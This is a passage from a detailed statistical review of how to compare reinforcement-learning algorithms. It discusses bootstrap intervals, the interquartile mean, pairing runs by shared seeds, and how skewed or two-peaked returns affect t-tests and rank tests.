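The median was also biased. SPR's average median from five runs differed by 0.03 from its median from 100 runs, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a version of DrQ. With three runs, SPR's bias relative to 100 runs was about 0.05 for the median and 0.006 for the IQM.

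The 100 runs cast doubt on two published rankings. OTR's published score was higher than DER's, but the new runs suggested that DER may be the better algorithm. CURL's published score was also higher than DER's, but the new runs strongly favoured DER. CURL's published score was the best of ten evaluations during training, and DER scored far above CURL when Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER in the same way. The number of runs had little to do with this second error, since CURL's result came from 20. Intervals and tests cannot correct for scoring two algorithms by different rules.

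The study also shows the danger of treating "not significant" as "no difference". SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it was with more runs.

### How many runs a bootstrap interval needs

Colas and colleagues tested the bootstrap on single tasks in 2019, counting a difference as detected whenever the 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the difference in means excluded zero. The false positive rate was very high with few runs, and they advised against using the method below 50 runs per algorithm. With five runs and a relative effect size of 0.5, the bootstrap detected the difference 20.6 per cent of the time and Welch's test 8.9 per cent. Much of that apparent advantage comes from the bootstrap's high false positive rate.

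The bootstrap gives false positives even with normally distributed scores, for two reasons. Resampling treats the observed runs as the whole population, so it underestimates the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 11 per cent with five runs per algorithm. The interval also extends only about 1.96 of these standard errors either side of the observed difference, as if the variance were known exactly, whereas Student's test allows for the uncertainty in the variance and uses 2.31. Together, these errors make the interval exclude zero whenever t exceeds about 1.75.

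Welch's test on the five-seed DDPG comparison gave t = 1.85 and p = 0.10. If the resampled differences were roughly normal, however, the bootstrap interval would run from about 75 to 2,689 points and exclude zero.

Pooling five runs on each of 26 games largely averages out the errors in estimating each game's variance, but the factor √((n − 1)/n) remains because it affects every game in the same direction. The table gives approximate false positive rates for a bootstrap interval around the difference in mean score, assuming normal scores and equal variances.

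| Runs per task and algorithm | One task | Average over 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 11% |
| 5 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8% | 6% |
| 20 | 6% | 6% |

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores, using 200 runs of DER per game. They drew 10,000 small sets of runs and counted how often the interval contained the value from all 200. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95 per cent coverage, and on many games they fell short even with 30. Intervals for averages over all 26 games needed only 5 to 10 runs, but were too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues' advice against the bootstrap is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' use of it, because the two concern different samples.

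The disagreement with Patterson and colleagues is more direct, because they recommend the bootstrap by default for single tasks. They prefer it because it assumes little about the shape of the distribution, and they accept that it needs more runs than a t-interval. In their own example, about 5 per cent of DQN runs on Puddle World fail badly, so a sample of ten runs includes no failure about 60 per cent of the time. In one such sample, the percentile bootstrap interval missed the true mean, because resampling cannot produce a failure that is not in the data. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task. A t-interval is safer with fewer than 20 runs, though it can't account for unseen failures either.

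Three seeds are far too few for a reliable bootstrap interval. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training language-model agents for tasks with several steps, resamples three seeds and then the test items within each seed. All three of its intervals exclude zero. If it resampled only the seeds, one resample in 27 would consist of the seed with the smallest difference repeated three times. That is more than the 2.5 per cent cut off at each end of a 95 per cent interval, so the interval would run from the smallest of the three differences to the largest. It would exclude zero whenever all three had the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time when two methods perform equally well. The paper describes its coverage as approximate and relies more on its method's lead in all nine combinations of seed and environment.

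Small samples can also give narrow intervals by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained its baselines on 20 seeds per task. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results.

Researchers whose experiments need little compute can avoid the problem by running many seeds. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) uses 350 matched seeds per condition and resamples the differences within pairs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) does the same with 50.

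### The runs that the IQM discards

Patterson and colleagues object that the IQM can hide the failures a user most needs to know about. In their experiments, DQN occasionally failed catastrophically in nearly every environment. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, some agents flew away and collected huge negative rewards, and in Cliff World, some learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

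On a single task, failures in up to a quarter of the runs can have no effect at all on the interquartile mean (IQM). An algorithm that crashes on two of ten seeds can therefore get the same IQM as if the researcher had deleted those runs.

According to Patterson and colleagues, the IQM's proposers reply that they designed it for collections of environments. Some Atari games are trivial and others nearly impossible, so the discarded scores come mostly from games that do little to separate algorithms. This is a good defence of using the IQM on a large benchmark, but not on a single task. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it on single tasks, discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs at each point on a learning curve, so the discarded runs can change from one point to the next.

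Pooling tasks can also hide failures. In *SUN* (2026), a study of agents that seek new experiences, one version of the method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median because it had collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. Those seeds lowered the mazes' average scores, which the median uses, but the IQM discarded them. The paper presents this as the reason to prefer the IQM, because it reports typical performance. The median's ranking would be more useful to someone who has to solve one of those mazes.

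The IQM can also stay the same when an algorithm improves on hard tasks. In the three-game example, raising the three lowest scores on game A to 0.2 would leave the IQM at 0.65. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the worst quarter of the runs or the optimality gap. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score such as human level, with runs above the target counted as zero. In the example, the improvement on game A would reduce the gap from 0.43 to 0.40. A performance profile also shows failures, because the curve drops early if many runs have very low scores.

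### The choice of tasks

A stratified bootstrap interval keeps the tasks fixed, so it reflects only the variation expected from new runs on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs on the full-length Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider.

What to resample depends on the claim. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, adapt these methods to AI agents that operate phone apps. They treat the apps as fixed because they chose them deliberately, but they resample the tasks within each app. Resampling only the repeated attempts at each task would ignore differences in difficulty between tasks and make the interval too narrow.

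In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of tasks matters. They ranked ten offline reinforcement-learning algorithms by IQM and optimality gap on 57 continuous-control datasets, then repeated the ranking on thousands of random subsets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both measures in 25 per cent of the subsets with 10 datasets and 15 per cent of those with 20, a problem that adding seeds would not fix.

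Omi and colleagues also found that, in 92 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings, such as learning rates, than between seeds. An interval computed over seeds does not account for that variation either.

### Which test matches which interval

Most of these intervals have a matching test. A 95 per cent interval from Welch's formula excludes zero exactly when Welch's test gives p < 0.05, so reporting the interval instead of the test changes only the presentation.

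| Interval | Matching test | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval for the difference in means, independent runs | Student's or Welch's t-test | Same calculation |
| t-interval for the mean difference within pairs | Paired t-test | Same calculation |
| Bootstrap interval for either of these differences | Welch's or paired t-test | More false positives with few runs |
| Interval for the probability of improvement on one task | Wilcoxon rank-sum test | The test assumes identical distributions under the null hypothesis |
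| Interval from the averages of all pairs of differences | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Same calculation |
| Interval for the difference in IQM | None of these | Compares trimmed means |

The less familiar signed-rank interval uses the average of every pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The eight differences between AM-CF and CM-RL in the experiment by Meng and colleagues give 36 averages. Discarding the three smallest and three largest leaves a 96 per cent interval for the typical lead, from 0.08 to 3.71 percentage points. The interval just excludes zero, in agreement with the test's p-value of 0.039.

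Agarwal and colleagues interpret the probability of improvement in a way that is close to a test. They call a result statistically significant if the interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5, and statistically meaningful if the upper end of the interval is above 0.75.

The IQM and the mean measure different things. An algorithm that usually wins but sometimes fails badly can have the higher IQM and the lower mean, so Welch's test and an IQM interval can favour different algorithms without either being wrong. On a single task, the closest test to an IQM comparison is Karen Yuen's 1974 test, which adapts Welch's test to trimmed means.

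Some researchers use the intervals as tests. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), for example, treats methods as different at the 5 per cent level if their IQM intervals do not overlap. Like the overlap check on means, this rule misses many real differences. When two intervals overlap, Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference itself.

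## Whether a shared seed makes two training runs alike

Colas and colleagues treat the runs of two algorithms as unpaired, while Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing them by seed to remove variation that both algorithms share. The right choice depends on how strongly the two algorithms' results correlate across seeds. With five seeds, the correlation must exceed about 0.3 for pairing to narrow the confidence interval.

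The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates a paired comparison with five illustrative scores for each of two algorithms, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99. Correlations between real training runs range from zero to about 0.99.

### A tax simulator in which the seed decides a great deal

Among results from more than a handful of seeds, the highest correlations come from Sharma's simulated economy of 100 households. Sharma compared taxation with and without a basic income under three objectives: output, equality, and a mix of the two. For each objective, Sharma calculated the correlation between matched runs in final output per head and in final wealth inequality. Five of the six correlations were between 0.91 and 0.99. The sixth, for inequality when the government pursued only output, was 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.36 to 0.86 based on 22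 pairs.

Correlations this high change the conclusions. Under the mixed objective, the interval for the basic income's effect on wealth inequality excluded zero only when Sharma paired the runs. For output per head, where the correlation was 0.99, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one. Both included zero, but only the paired interval ruled out large gains and losses.

Sharma's explanation is that training converges to one of a few fiscal regimes, or combinations of taxes and spending, and that the seed determines which one. Adding a basic income adjusts the policy within that regime. Two runs with the same seed therefore end in the same regime, so subtracting one score from the other removes the large differences between regimes.

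As evidence, Sharma compares the distance between matched runs with the spread across seeds. The median distance was 6 to 15 per cent of the spread for output per head, depending on the objective, and 53 to 67 per cent for wealth inequality. These figures do not really test the explanation, because Sharma calculated them from the same outcomes that gave the high correlations, and strongly correlated scores usually lie close together relative to their spread. The larger distances for inequality probably reflect the effect of the basic income, since the median distance under the mixed objective was 0.0405, almost the same as the average effect of 0.039. Checking whether the learned tax rates form clusters would be a better test.

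The comparison is also a favourable case for pairing. The two systems have the same learning algorithm, hyperparameters, training length and households. They differ only in whether the government controls the share of output it pays out as basic income. A seed that leads one to a high-tax regime will probably lead the other there too. There is less reason to expect this of SAC and TD3, which have different update rules. Sharma acknowledges that the gains may shrink when two algorithms use the seed for different random processes, and does not settle how far the result applies beyond this simulator.

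### Why a seed can matter without making runs alike

Let *S* stand for whatever two matched runs share, such as their initial weights, and suppose that all their other randomness is independent. Let *f*(*S*) be algorithm A's score averaged over that other randomness, and *g*(*S*) the same average for algorithm B. The covariance between the two scores is then

Cov(*f*(*S*), *g*(*S*)).

Sharing *S* therefore helps only if some values of *S* are better than others on average, and better for both algorithms. Suppose that the variance of *f*(*S*) is a share *p*(A) of the total variance of A's scores, and define *p*(B) in the same way. The seed-level correlation then cannot exceed

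√(*p*(A) × *p*(B)).

A factor can have a large effect on every run without making runs that share it correlated. Suppose one fair coin represents the initial weights, another represents everything else, and a run succeeds when both land on the same side. Turning over the first coin always changes the result. But half the runs from either set of weights succeed, so neither set is better, and the results of two runs that share only their weights have a correlation of zero.

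In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) trained DQN on the Atari game Breakout in groups of five runs to measure the effect of changing one source of randomness while keeping the rest fixed.

| What differed between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
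| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |
| Randomness in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Nondeterministic arithmetic on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Choice of training samples | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the arithmetic row shows that runs can differ even when every seed is the same. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to tiny numerical differences that eventually change an action, and with it the data the agent learns from.

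The game row is the most relevant to pairing. Its five agents had the same initial weights, exploration seed and sampling seed, but the game randomly repeated their previous action a quarter of the time. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the shared exploration and sampling seeds lost their benefit almost at once, because the agents soon reached different states. Two different algorithms would probably diverge at least as fast, since they choose different actions even when the game's randomness is the same for both.

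The initial weights produced the largest relative spread, but the coin example shows why this alone isn't a reason to share them. To find out whether some weights are better than others, a researcher has to train several runs from each set of weights and vary everything else.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether runs with a shared starting point turn out alike. They used DrQ-v2, an algorithm that controls simulated robots from camera images, on five tasks from the DeepMind Control benchmark where its scores varied most relative to their mean. For each task they created ten starting points, each consisting of initial weights and some early experience from random actions, and trained two runs from each with independent randomness. The correlation between the two runs was small on all five tasks and fluctuated around zero throughout training.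 Some runs on the walking task never learned, but the starting point does not seem to have determined which ones.

This result is evidence against the idea that bad luck at the start affects all later learning, at least on these tasks, but it is imprecise. With ten pairs, an estimated correlation of zero at any one point in training has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.63. If the true correlation is the same on all five tasks, the combined interval is about ±0.3, so a strong correlation is unlikely. The starting points also covered only early experience, about 4,000 of the million frames in each run, whereas a fully shared seed can fix later starting positions too.

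Both runs in each pair used the same algorithm, which should make a high correlation more likely. Nobody seems to have published the seed-level correlation between different algorithms on the standard control or Atari benchmarks, so the evidence for treating their runs as unrelated is indirect.

### Splitting the variance by source

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, compared an LSTM, which has a memory, with a smaller network without one, using the same 30 seeds for both. Each learned to find and pick up a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. The seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random numbers for choosing actions. Training ran on a CPU, and rerunning a seed reproduced the final weights exactly, so nondeterministic arithmetic could not weaken the effect of the seed.

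The LSTM succeeded on 84.0 per cent of test maps and the other network on 58.9 per cent, with standard deviations across seeds of 8.7 and 8.2 points. The interval for the difference, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 12.2. Unrelated scores would give a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0, so the correlation between the paired scores is about zero. Reveron-Fonseca's sample-size calculations imply a correlation of about 0.05. With 30 pairs, the true correlation could be between roughly −0.4 and 0.3.

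A second experiment compared the LSTM with a version that erased its memory before every step. The two had the same number of parameters, the same learning rate and the same 20 seeds, so they were about as similar as Sharma's two tax systems. The published intervals again imply a correlation close to zero between their scores. The full LSTM succeeded on 95 per cent of episodes, so its scores could not vary much across seeds, but the result still shows that two similar systems need not have correlated scores.

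Reveron-Fonseca also tested each trained agent several times on the same maps to separate three sources of variation: the training seed, the map and the random choice of actions during evaluation. For the network without memory, the variance between maps was 28 times the variance between seeds. If the researcher had tested the two networks on different sets of 64 maps, the choice of maps would have added an error with a standard deviation of 3.8 points to this network's mean, however many seeds it had. Testing both on the same maps removes the part of the error that affects them equally. Welch's test benefits from this as much as a paired test does, because a fixed set of maps shifts all of a network's scores together.

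Evaluation noise also limits the correlation. When Reveron-Fonseca evaluated the same trained networks twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.70 for the other network. If the evaluation errors of the two networks are independent, the correlation between their scores cannot exceed √(0.81 × 0.70) = 0.75, even if the seed affects both in the same way. More evaluation episodes would raise this limit.

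In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) varied the training data as well as the seed. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model, which operates websites from screenshots, to correct three of its recurring mistakes. For each mistake, they collected three independent batches of training data and trained on each batch with the same eight seeds. They scored the model by the share of new screens on which it took the right action.

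The training seed accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance for any mistake. The batch of data accounted for 16 to 22 per cent for the two easier corrections and 48 per cent for the hardest. Much of the rest was variation between runs that neither factor explained. In one case, retraining an identical configuration changed the score from 0.05 to 0.86.

These shares can serve as *p*(A) in the formula above. If a competing method had the same shares, sharing only the training seed would give a correlation of at most about 0.10, and sharing the data batch could give up to 0.48 on the hardest correction. The second figure is very uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from three batches could be off by a factor of two or more. Still, Sahu and Pandey reasonably advise controlling the data first and the seed second.

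As with checkpoints, pairing on data only works if there are several batches, and the batches must be independent. When Sahu and Pandey took subsamples of one batch instead, the standard deviation on the hardest correction fell from 0.36 to 0.18 and the complete failures disappeared.

Sometimes results vary little across seeds, so pairing has little variation to remove. In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model to click on the right part of a screen, starting from one fixed checkpoint and using three seeds. Its accuracy varied by only 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on the three benchmarks they report. They repeated only this configuration, so their results can't be used to estimate the correlation between methods.

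Together, these studies favour pairing on training data, or on starting checkpoints if there are several, over pairing on initial weights and streams of random numbers. The same data can help or hurt both algorithms throughout training, whereas the effect of a random number depends on what the agent is doing when the program draws it.

### Correlations in other published scores

A reader can calculate the correlation directly from scores listed by seed. If a paper gives only the standard deviations of the two algorithms' scores, *s*(A) and *s*(B), and that of their paired differences, *s*(d), the correlation is

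[*s*(A)² + *s*(B)² − *s*(d)²] / [2 × *s*(A) × *s*(B)].

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate the correlation between two algorithms' scores across shared seeds. It compares GRPO with VEPO, a variant that adds a bonus for unlikely correct answers, on three shared seeds and six mathematics benchmarks. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO's lead in average accuracy was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the differences have a standard deviation of 0.17. The scores had standard deviations of 0.46 for GRPO and 0.60 for VEPO. Together, these give a correlation of 0.98. The same calculation gives 0.81 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

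These values are high, but three pairs are too few to establish them. The lead is also large enough to detect without pairing. For the smaller model, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.009 and the paired t-test about 0.002.

Meng and colleagues' scores for CM-RL and AM-CF give a less favourable result, a correlation of 0.34 over eight seeds despite the shared initial weights and data order.

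| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax policy with and without basic income | 22 | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.36 to 0.86 for the lowest |
| DrQ-v2 against itself, sharing only the starting point | 10 per task | About 0 | −0.63 to 0.63 for one task |
| LSTM and network without memory | 30 | About 0 | −0.4 to 0.3 |
| AM-CF and CM-RL | 8 | 0.34 | −0.48 to 0.84 |
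| VEPO and GRPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 3 | 0.98 | Cannot be calculated |
| VEPO and GRPO, 7 billion parameters | 3 | 0.81 | Cannot be calculated |
| Cue-GRPO and GRPO, 256 answers per problem | 3 | 0.97 | Cannot be calculated |
| Cue-GRPO and GRPO, one answer per problem | 3 | About −1 | Cannot be calculated |

The high positive values all come from comparing a system with a small modification of it. Such comparisons are common in research on language models, where many new methods add a term to GRPO. But the last two rows come from different metrics on the same trained models, so a correlation for one metric may not hold for another.

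### Estimating the correlation from a few pairs

The intervals in the table use a method due to the statistician R. A. Fisher. For an observed correlation *r*, the quantity

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

is roughly normal with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of pairs. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives the interval. With three pairs, the formula divides by zero, which is why some rows have no interval.

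| Pairs | Interval if the observed correlation is 0.5 | Interval if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

Five pairs of runs are too few to decide reliably whether to use a paired test. If two algorithms' scores are uncorrelated, the observed correlation will exceed the break-even value of 0.31 about 31 per cent of the time. If the true correlation is 0.5, the observed one will fall below 0.31 about a third of the time.

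One seed can also dominate the estimated correlation. On seed 37, AM-CF had its best score and CM-RL its second best. Without that seed, the correlation between their scores drops from 0.34 to 0.12. Plotting one algorithm's scores against the other's makes such cases easy to spot.

A researcher with few seeds per task can combine several similar tasks by averaging their *z* values. With ten pairs per task and different seeds for each task, the standard error is 0.17 for five tasks, compared with 0.38 for one. This assumes the correlation is similar across tasks.

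Before training the new algorithm, a researcher can also follow Bjorck and colleagues and train the baseline twice from each shared starting point or data batch, with the remaining randomness independent. The correlation between the two runs estimates *p*(A). If *p*(A) is 0.1, sharing that factor cannot give the baseline a correlation above √0.1, or about 0.32, with any other algorithm.

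## How skewed, two-peaked and outlier-prone returns affect each test

The seed-level correlation helps to decide between a paired and an independent test, but the shape of the score distributions affects both kinds.

### What scores look like over many seeds

*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 100 runs each of PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks. Some of the PPO score distributions are close to normal, some have one peak and a long tail, and some have two peaks.

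DQN's returns on Mountain Car have two peaks. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, found a more extreme case on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. About 70 per cent of 250 DQN runs failed, with returns around 20, and about 30 per cent had returns around 250, so the mean of roughly 89 is far from both groups. About a third of experiments with three runs would contain only failed runs.

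An algorithm's settings can also change the shape of its return distribution. In the same study, DQN's scores on Puddle World had peaks near −600 and −200 for every step size (how far each update moves the network's weights), but smaller step sizes put more runs in the better group, near −200. On Cartpole, one step size gave the best successful runs, another the fewest failures and a third the highest mean.

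In some experiments, good and bad runs are clearly separated. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) trained agents to solve algebraic equations step by step. On the larger benchmark, every run either learned the task or got stuck, and none had an accuracy between 0.10 and 0.27. The best training method averaged 0.63 accuracy over eight runs, but six of them scored between 0.69 and 0.91 and the other two about 0.02.

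Other distributions are harder to divide into distinct groups. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, 50 runs of ordinary Q-learning on a simulated gene therapy formed a dense cluster of low returns and a broad range of higher ones. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 with no clear gap, so a few bad runs cannot explain the spread.

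Scores with a ceiling, such as success rates, can have a long tail on the low side. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) gives results for one robot-training method on 16 seeds. The best four runs succeeded in 84 to 89 per cent of attempts and the worst four in 11 to 53 per cent.

Bjorck and colleagues found the cause of a tail like this when they trained DrQ-v2 with 40 seeds on each of five control tasks. On the walking task, several runs had learned nothing halfway through training, and most of those never recovered, while the other runs had fairly similar scores. In the failed runs, the network's outputs had grown so large that the robot's actions stayed at their limits, where the learning signal almost vanishes. Combining several fixes, such as rescaling the activity of the network's last hidden layer, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks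 by more than a factor of three. Once a researcher has noticed such failures, fixing the algorithm helps more than any choice of test.

### Failures that a small sample misses

Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed in 5 per cent of runs on Puddle World. At that rate, ten runs will usually include no failure, and a researcher would need 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence that failures are rare, since an algorithm that fails a quarter of the time would still have ten such runs about 6 per cent of the time.

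If a sample contains no failures, its mean is too high and its standard deviation is too small, and both errors make the t statistic larger. Suppose algorithm A scores about 100 in 95 per cent of runs, with a standard deviation of 5, and scores 0 in the rest. Algorithm B never fails and scores about 95, with the same standard deviation of 5. Both have a mean of 95, so a sound test of means at the 0.05 level would wrongly favour A in 2.5 per cent of experiments. The table gives approximate rates for the actual tests.

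| Runs per algorithm | A never fails | Welch's test favours A | Rank-sum test favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 34% | 35% |
| 30 | 21% | 21% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 7% | Nearly 100% |

Welch's test improves with more runs because the sample is more likely to include failures, which raise the standard deviation. The rank-sum test gets worse as a test of means because A beats B in about 72 per cent of pairings, and more runs make that easier to detect. A stricter threshold of 0.01 helps only partly, since Welch's test with ten runs would still favour A in about 18 per cent of experiments.

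One extreme failure among an algorithm's runs can stop a t-test from detecting any difference, even one that the failure itself caused. Suppose one of the *N* runs lies a distance *d* from the others, and all other variation is negligible. That run moves the mean by *d*/*N*, but it also makes the standard error *d*/*N*, so t is about 1 in absolute value however large *d* is.

### The simulation by Colas and colleagues

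Colas and colleagues (2019) measured how the shape of the scores affects each test. They drew artificial scores from a normal distribution, a log-normal distribution (which has a long upper tail), and an even mixture of two normal distributions (which has two peaks). They scaled all three to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also drew samples from their 192 SAC scores and 192 TD3 scores.

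To estimate a false positive rate, they aligned the centres of two distributions, drew equal numbers of runs from each and applied a test at the 0.05 level. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of test, distributions and number of runs, so an estimate near 5 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. In some conditions they doubled the second distribution's standard deviation.

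| Distributions compared | Standard deviations | Student's and Welch's tests | Rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two log-normal | Equal | About 5% | About 5% or less |
| Two log-normal | One doubled | About 7%, even with 50 runs | 5% or less above ten runs |
| Two two-peaked | One doubled | About 5% from ten runs | Above 10% for any number of runs |
| Log-normal and a symmetric one | Equal | Slightly above 5% | Far above 5%, rising with more runs |
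| Normal and log-normal | Log-normal doubled | About 10%, even with many runs | Far above 5%, rising with more runs |

With the real SAC and TD3 scores, they found only a small increase in the rate, and only for a t-test on ranks. They concluded that the t-tests were the most robust, with Welch's slightly ahead of Student's, and that the usual advice to use a rank test for non-normal scores fails when the two distributions differ.

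### When skew cancels

Skewness is a number that measures asymmetry. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, positive if the long tail is on the high side and negative if it is on the low side. If two algorithms have skewness γ₁ and γ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and *N* runs each, the difference between their mean scores has skewness

(γ₁σ₁³ − γ₂σ₂³) / [√*N* × (σ₁² + σ₂²)^(3/2)].

If both algorithms' returns have the same skewness and standard deviation, the numerator is zero, so the t-tests work well however far each distribution is from normal.

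If both return distributions have skewness γ but one has twice the standard deviation of the other, the difference in sample means has an absolute skewness of 0.63γ/√*N*. If one distribution is symmetric and the other has skewness γ, the absolute skewness is 0.35γ/√*N* when their standard deviations are equal and 0.72γ/√*N* when the skewed one has twice the standard deviation. The false positive rates in the simulation follow roughly the same order and are highest in the last case.

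The skewness of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so four times as many runs only halve it. Colas and colleagues write that the false-positive rate stays near 10 per cent regardless of sample size. But it must eventually return to 5 per cent, since the means of very large samples are almost normal, though this takes many more runs than most researchers can carry out.

The false positives mostly go in one direction, which depends on the side of the long tail. When the tail is on the high side, a sample that misses it has a low mean and a small standard deviation, so the test wrongly shows that algorithm to be worse. In reinforcement learning the tail often consists of failed runs with low returns, so false positives tend to favour the unreliable algorithm, as they favoured A in the example.

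Equal skew cancels less well when a researcher compares three algorithms in one test. *Empirical Likelihood-Based ANOVA for Trimmed Means* reports simulations of three groups drawn from the same log-normal distribution. With 20 values per group, the multi-group version of Welch's test had a false positive rate of 7.3 per cent, while the F-test, which extends Student's test, had a rate of 4.4 per cent. Welch's version gives more weight to groups with small observed variances. In data with a long upper tail, those groups also tend to have low means, so the weights introduce a bias that subtracting one mean from another avoids.

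### Which of the rank-sum test's errors are real

Colas and colleagues aligned the medians of the two distributions to measure the false positive rate of the rank-sum test. But the test detects whether runs of one algorithm beat runs of the other more than half the time, which can happen even when the medians are equal.

For example, one algorithm's returns might follow a standard normal distribution and the other's a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, rescaled and shifted to have the same standard deviation and median as the normal. A log-normal run would then beat a normal run in about 56 per cent of pairings. The rank-sum test would detect this difference in about 7 per cent of experiments with 10 runs per algorithm, 11 per cent with 20, 19 per cent with 50 and 33 per cent with 100. Matching the means instead of the medians would still leave the pairings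 uneven, because the log-normal run would win only 46 per cent of them.

The rate rises with sample size because larger samples make it easier to detect that one algorithm wins 56 per cent of the time. Rejecting the null hypothesis is an error if the researcher wants to compare medians or means, but correct if the question is which algorithm wins more often. Colas and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the growing number of runs in the log-normal distribution's upper tail, which rank above every run of the other algorithm. The number of such runs does grow, but their share of the sample stays the same.

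The result for two-peaked scores with unequal standard deviations is a real fault of the test, the same one Grendár found with normal scores. Suppose algorithm C scores very close to −1 or 1 with equal chance, and algorithm D scores very close to −2 or 2 with equal chance. Each wins half the time. A run of D beats every run of C if it falls in D's upper peak and loses to every run of C if it falls in the lower one, so D's share of wins is the fraction of its *N* runs in the upper peak. That fraction has a variance of 1/(4*N*), but the test's formula gives only about 1/(6*N*). The test therefore finds a difference about 11 per cent of the time for any reasonably large *N*, which agrees with the simulation.

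### Power under skew

When two algorithms' returns have the same skewed distribution apart from a shift, the rank-sum test can be much more powerful than Welch's. The table gives the power Colas and colleagues found with 20 runs per algorithm and a relative effect size of 0.5.

| Distribution of scores | Welch's test | Rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 34% | 32% |
| Both two-peaked | 33% | 36% |
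| Both log-normal | 40% | 63% |
| Real SAC and TD3 scores, shifted to this effect size | 37% | 49% |

In a log-normal distribution, many runs crowd near the lower end. Shifting one algorithm's scores up a little moves many of its runs past the other's, which a rank test detects. The few runs in the long tail greatly increase the standard deviation, which weakens Welch's test, but they hardly affect the ranks. The same would be true of returns that crowd near a ceiling with a few failures far below, provided both algorithms fail equally often.

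The rank-sum test's advantage over Welch's test depends on having enough runs. With five runs per algorithm, the two tests detected the difference between the log-normal distributions 12 and 13 per cent of the time. With 50 runs, Welch's test detected it 72 per cent of the time and the rank-sum test 96 per cent.

The ranking can reverse when the two distributions have different shapes. Colas and colleagues compared a log-normal distribution with a two-peaked one that had twice its standard deviation and a higher centre, again with an effect size of 0.5. With 100 runs per algorithm, Welch's test had 94 per cent power and the rank-sum test only 9 per cent. The two peaks are so far apart that a run in the upper one probably beats nearly every log-normal run, and a run in the lower one loses to nearly all of them. Each algorithm therefore wins about half the time even though their centres differ,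 so the rank-sum test rarely detects a difference.

DQN's scores on Cartpole could produce a similar conflict. An algorithm that scored 60 in every run would have a lower mean than DQN's 89 but would beat DQN in about 70 per cent of pairings. With enough runs, Welch's test would favour DQN and the rank-sum test would favour the other algorithm.

The simulation also compares SAC and TD3 at their measured difference, but the results table has a mistake. It gives the rank-sum test 11 per cent power with two runs per algorithm, which is impossible because the test's smallest p-value is then 0.33. It also gives Student's test zero power, although the study found that this test has some power with two runs in every other case. The headings of the first four columns appear to be in the wrong order, and every value becomes possible if the two rank-based tests come first.

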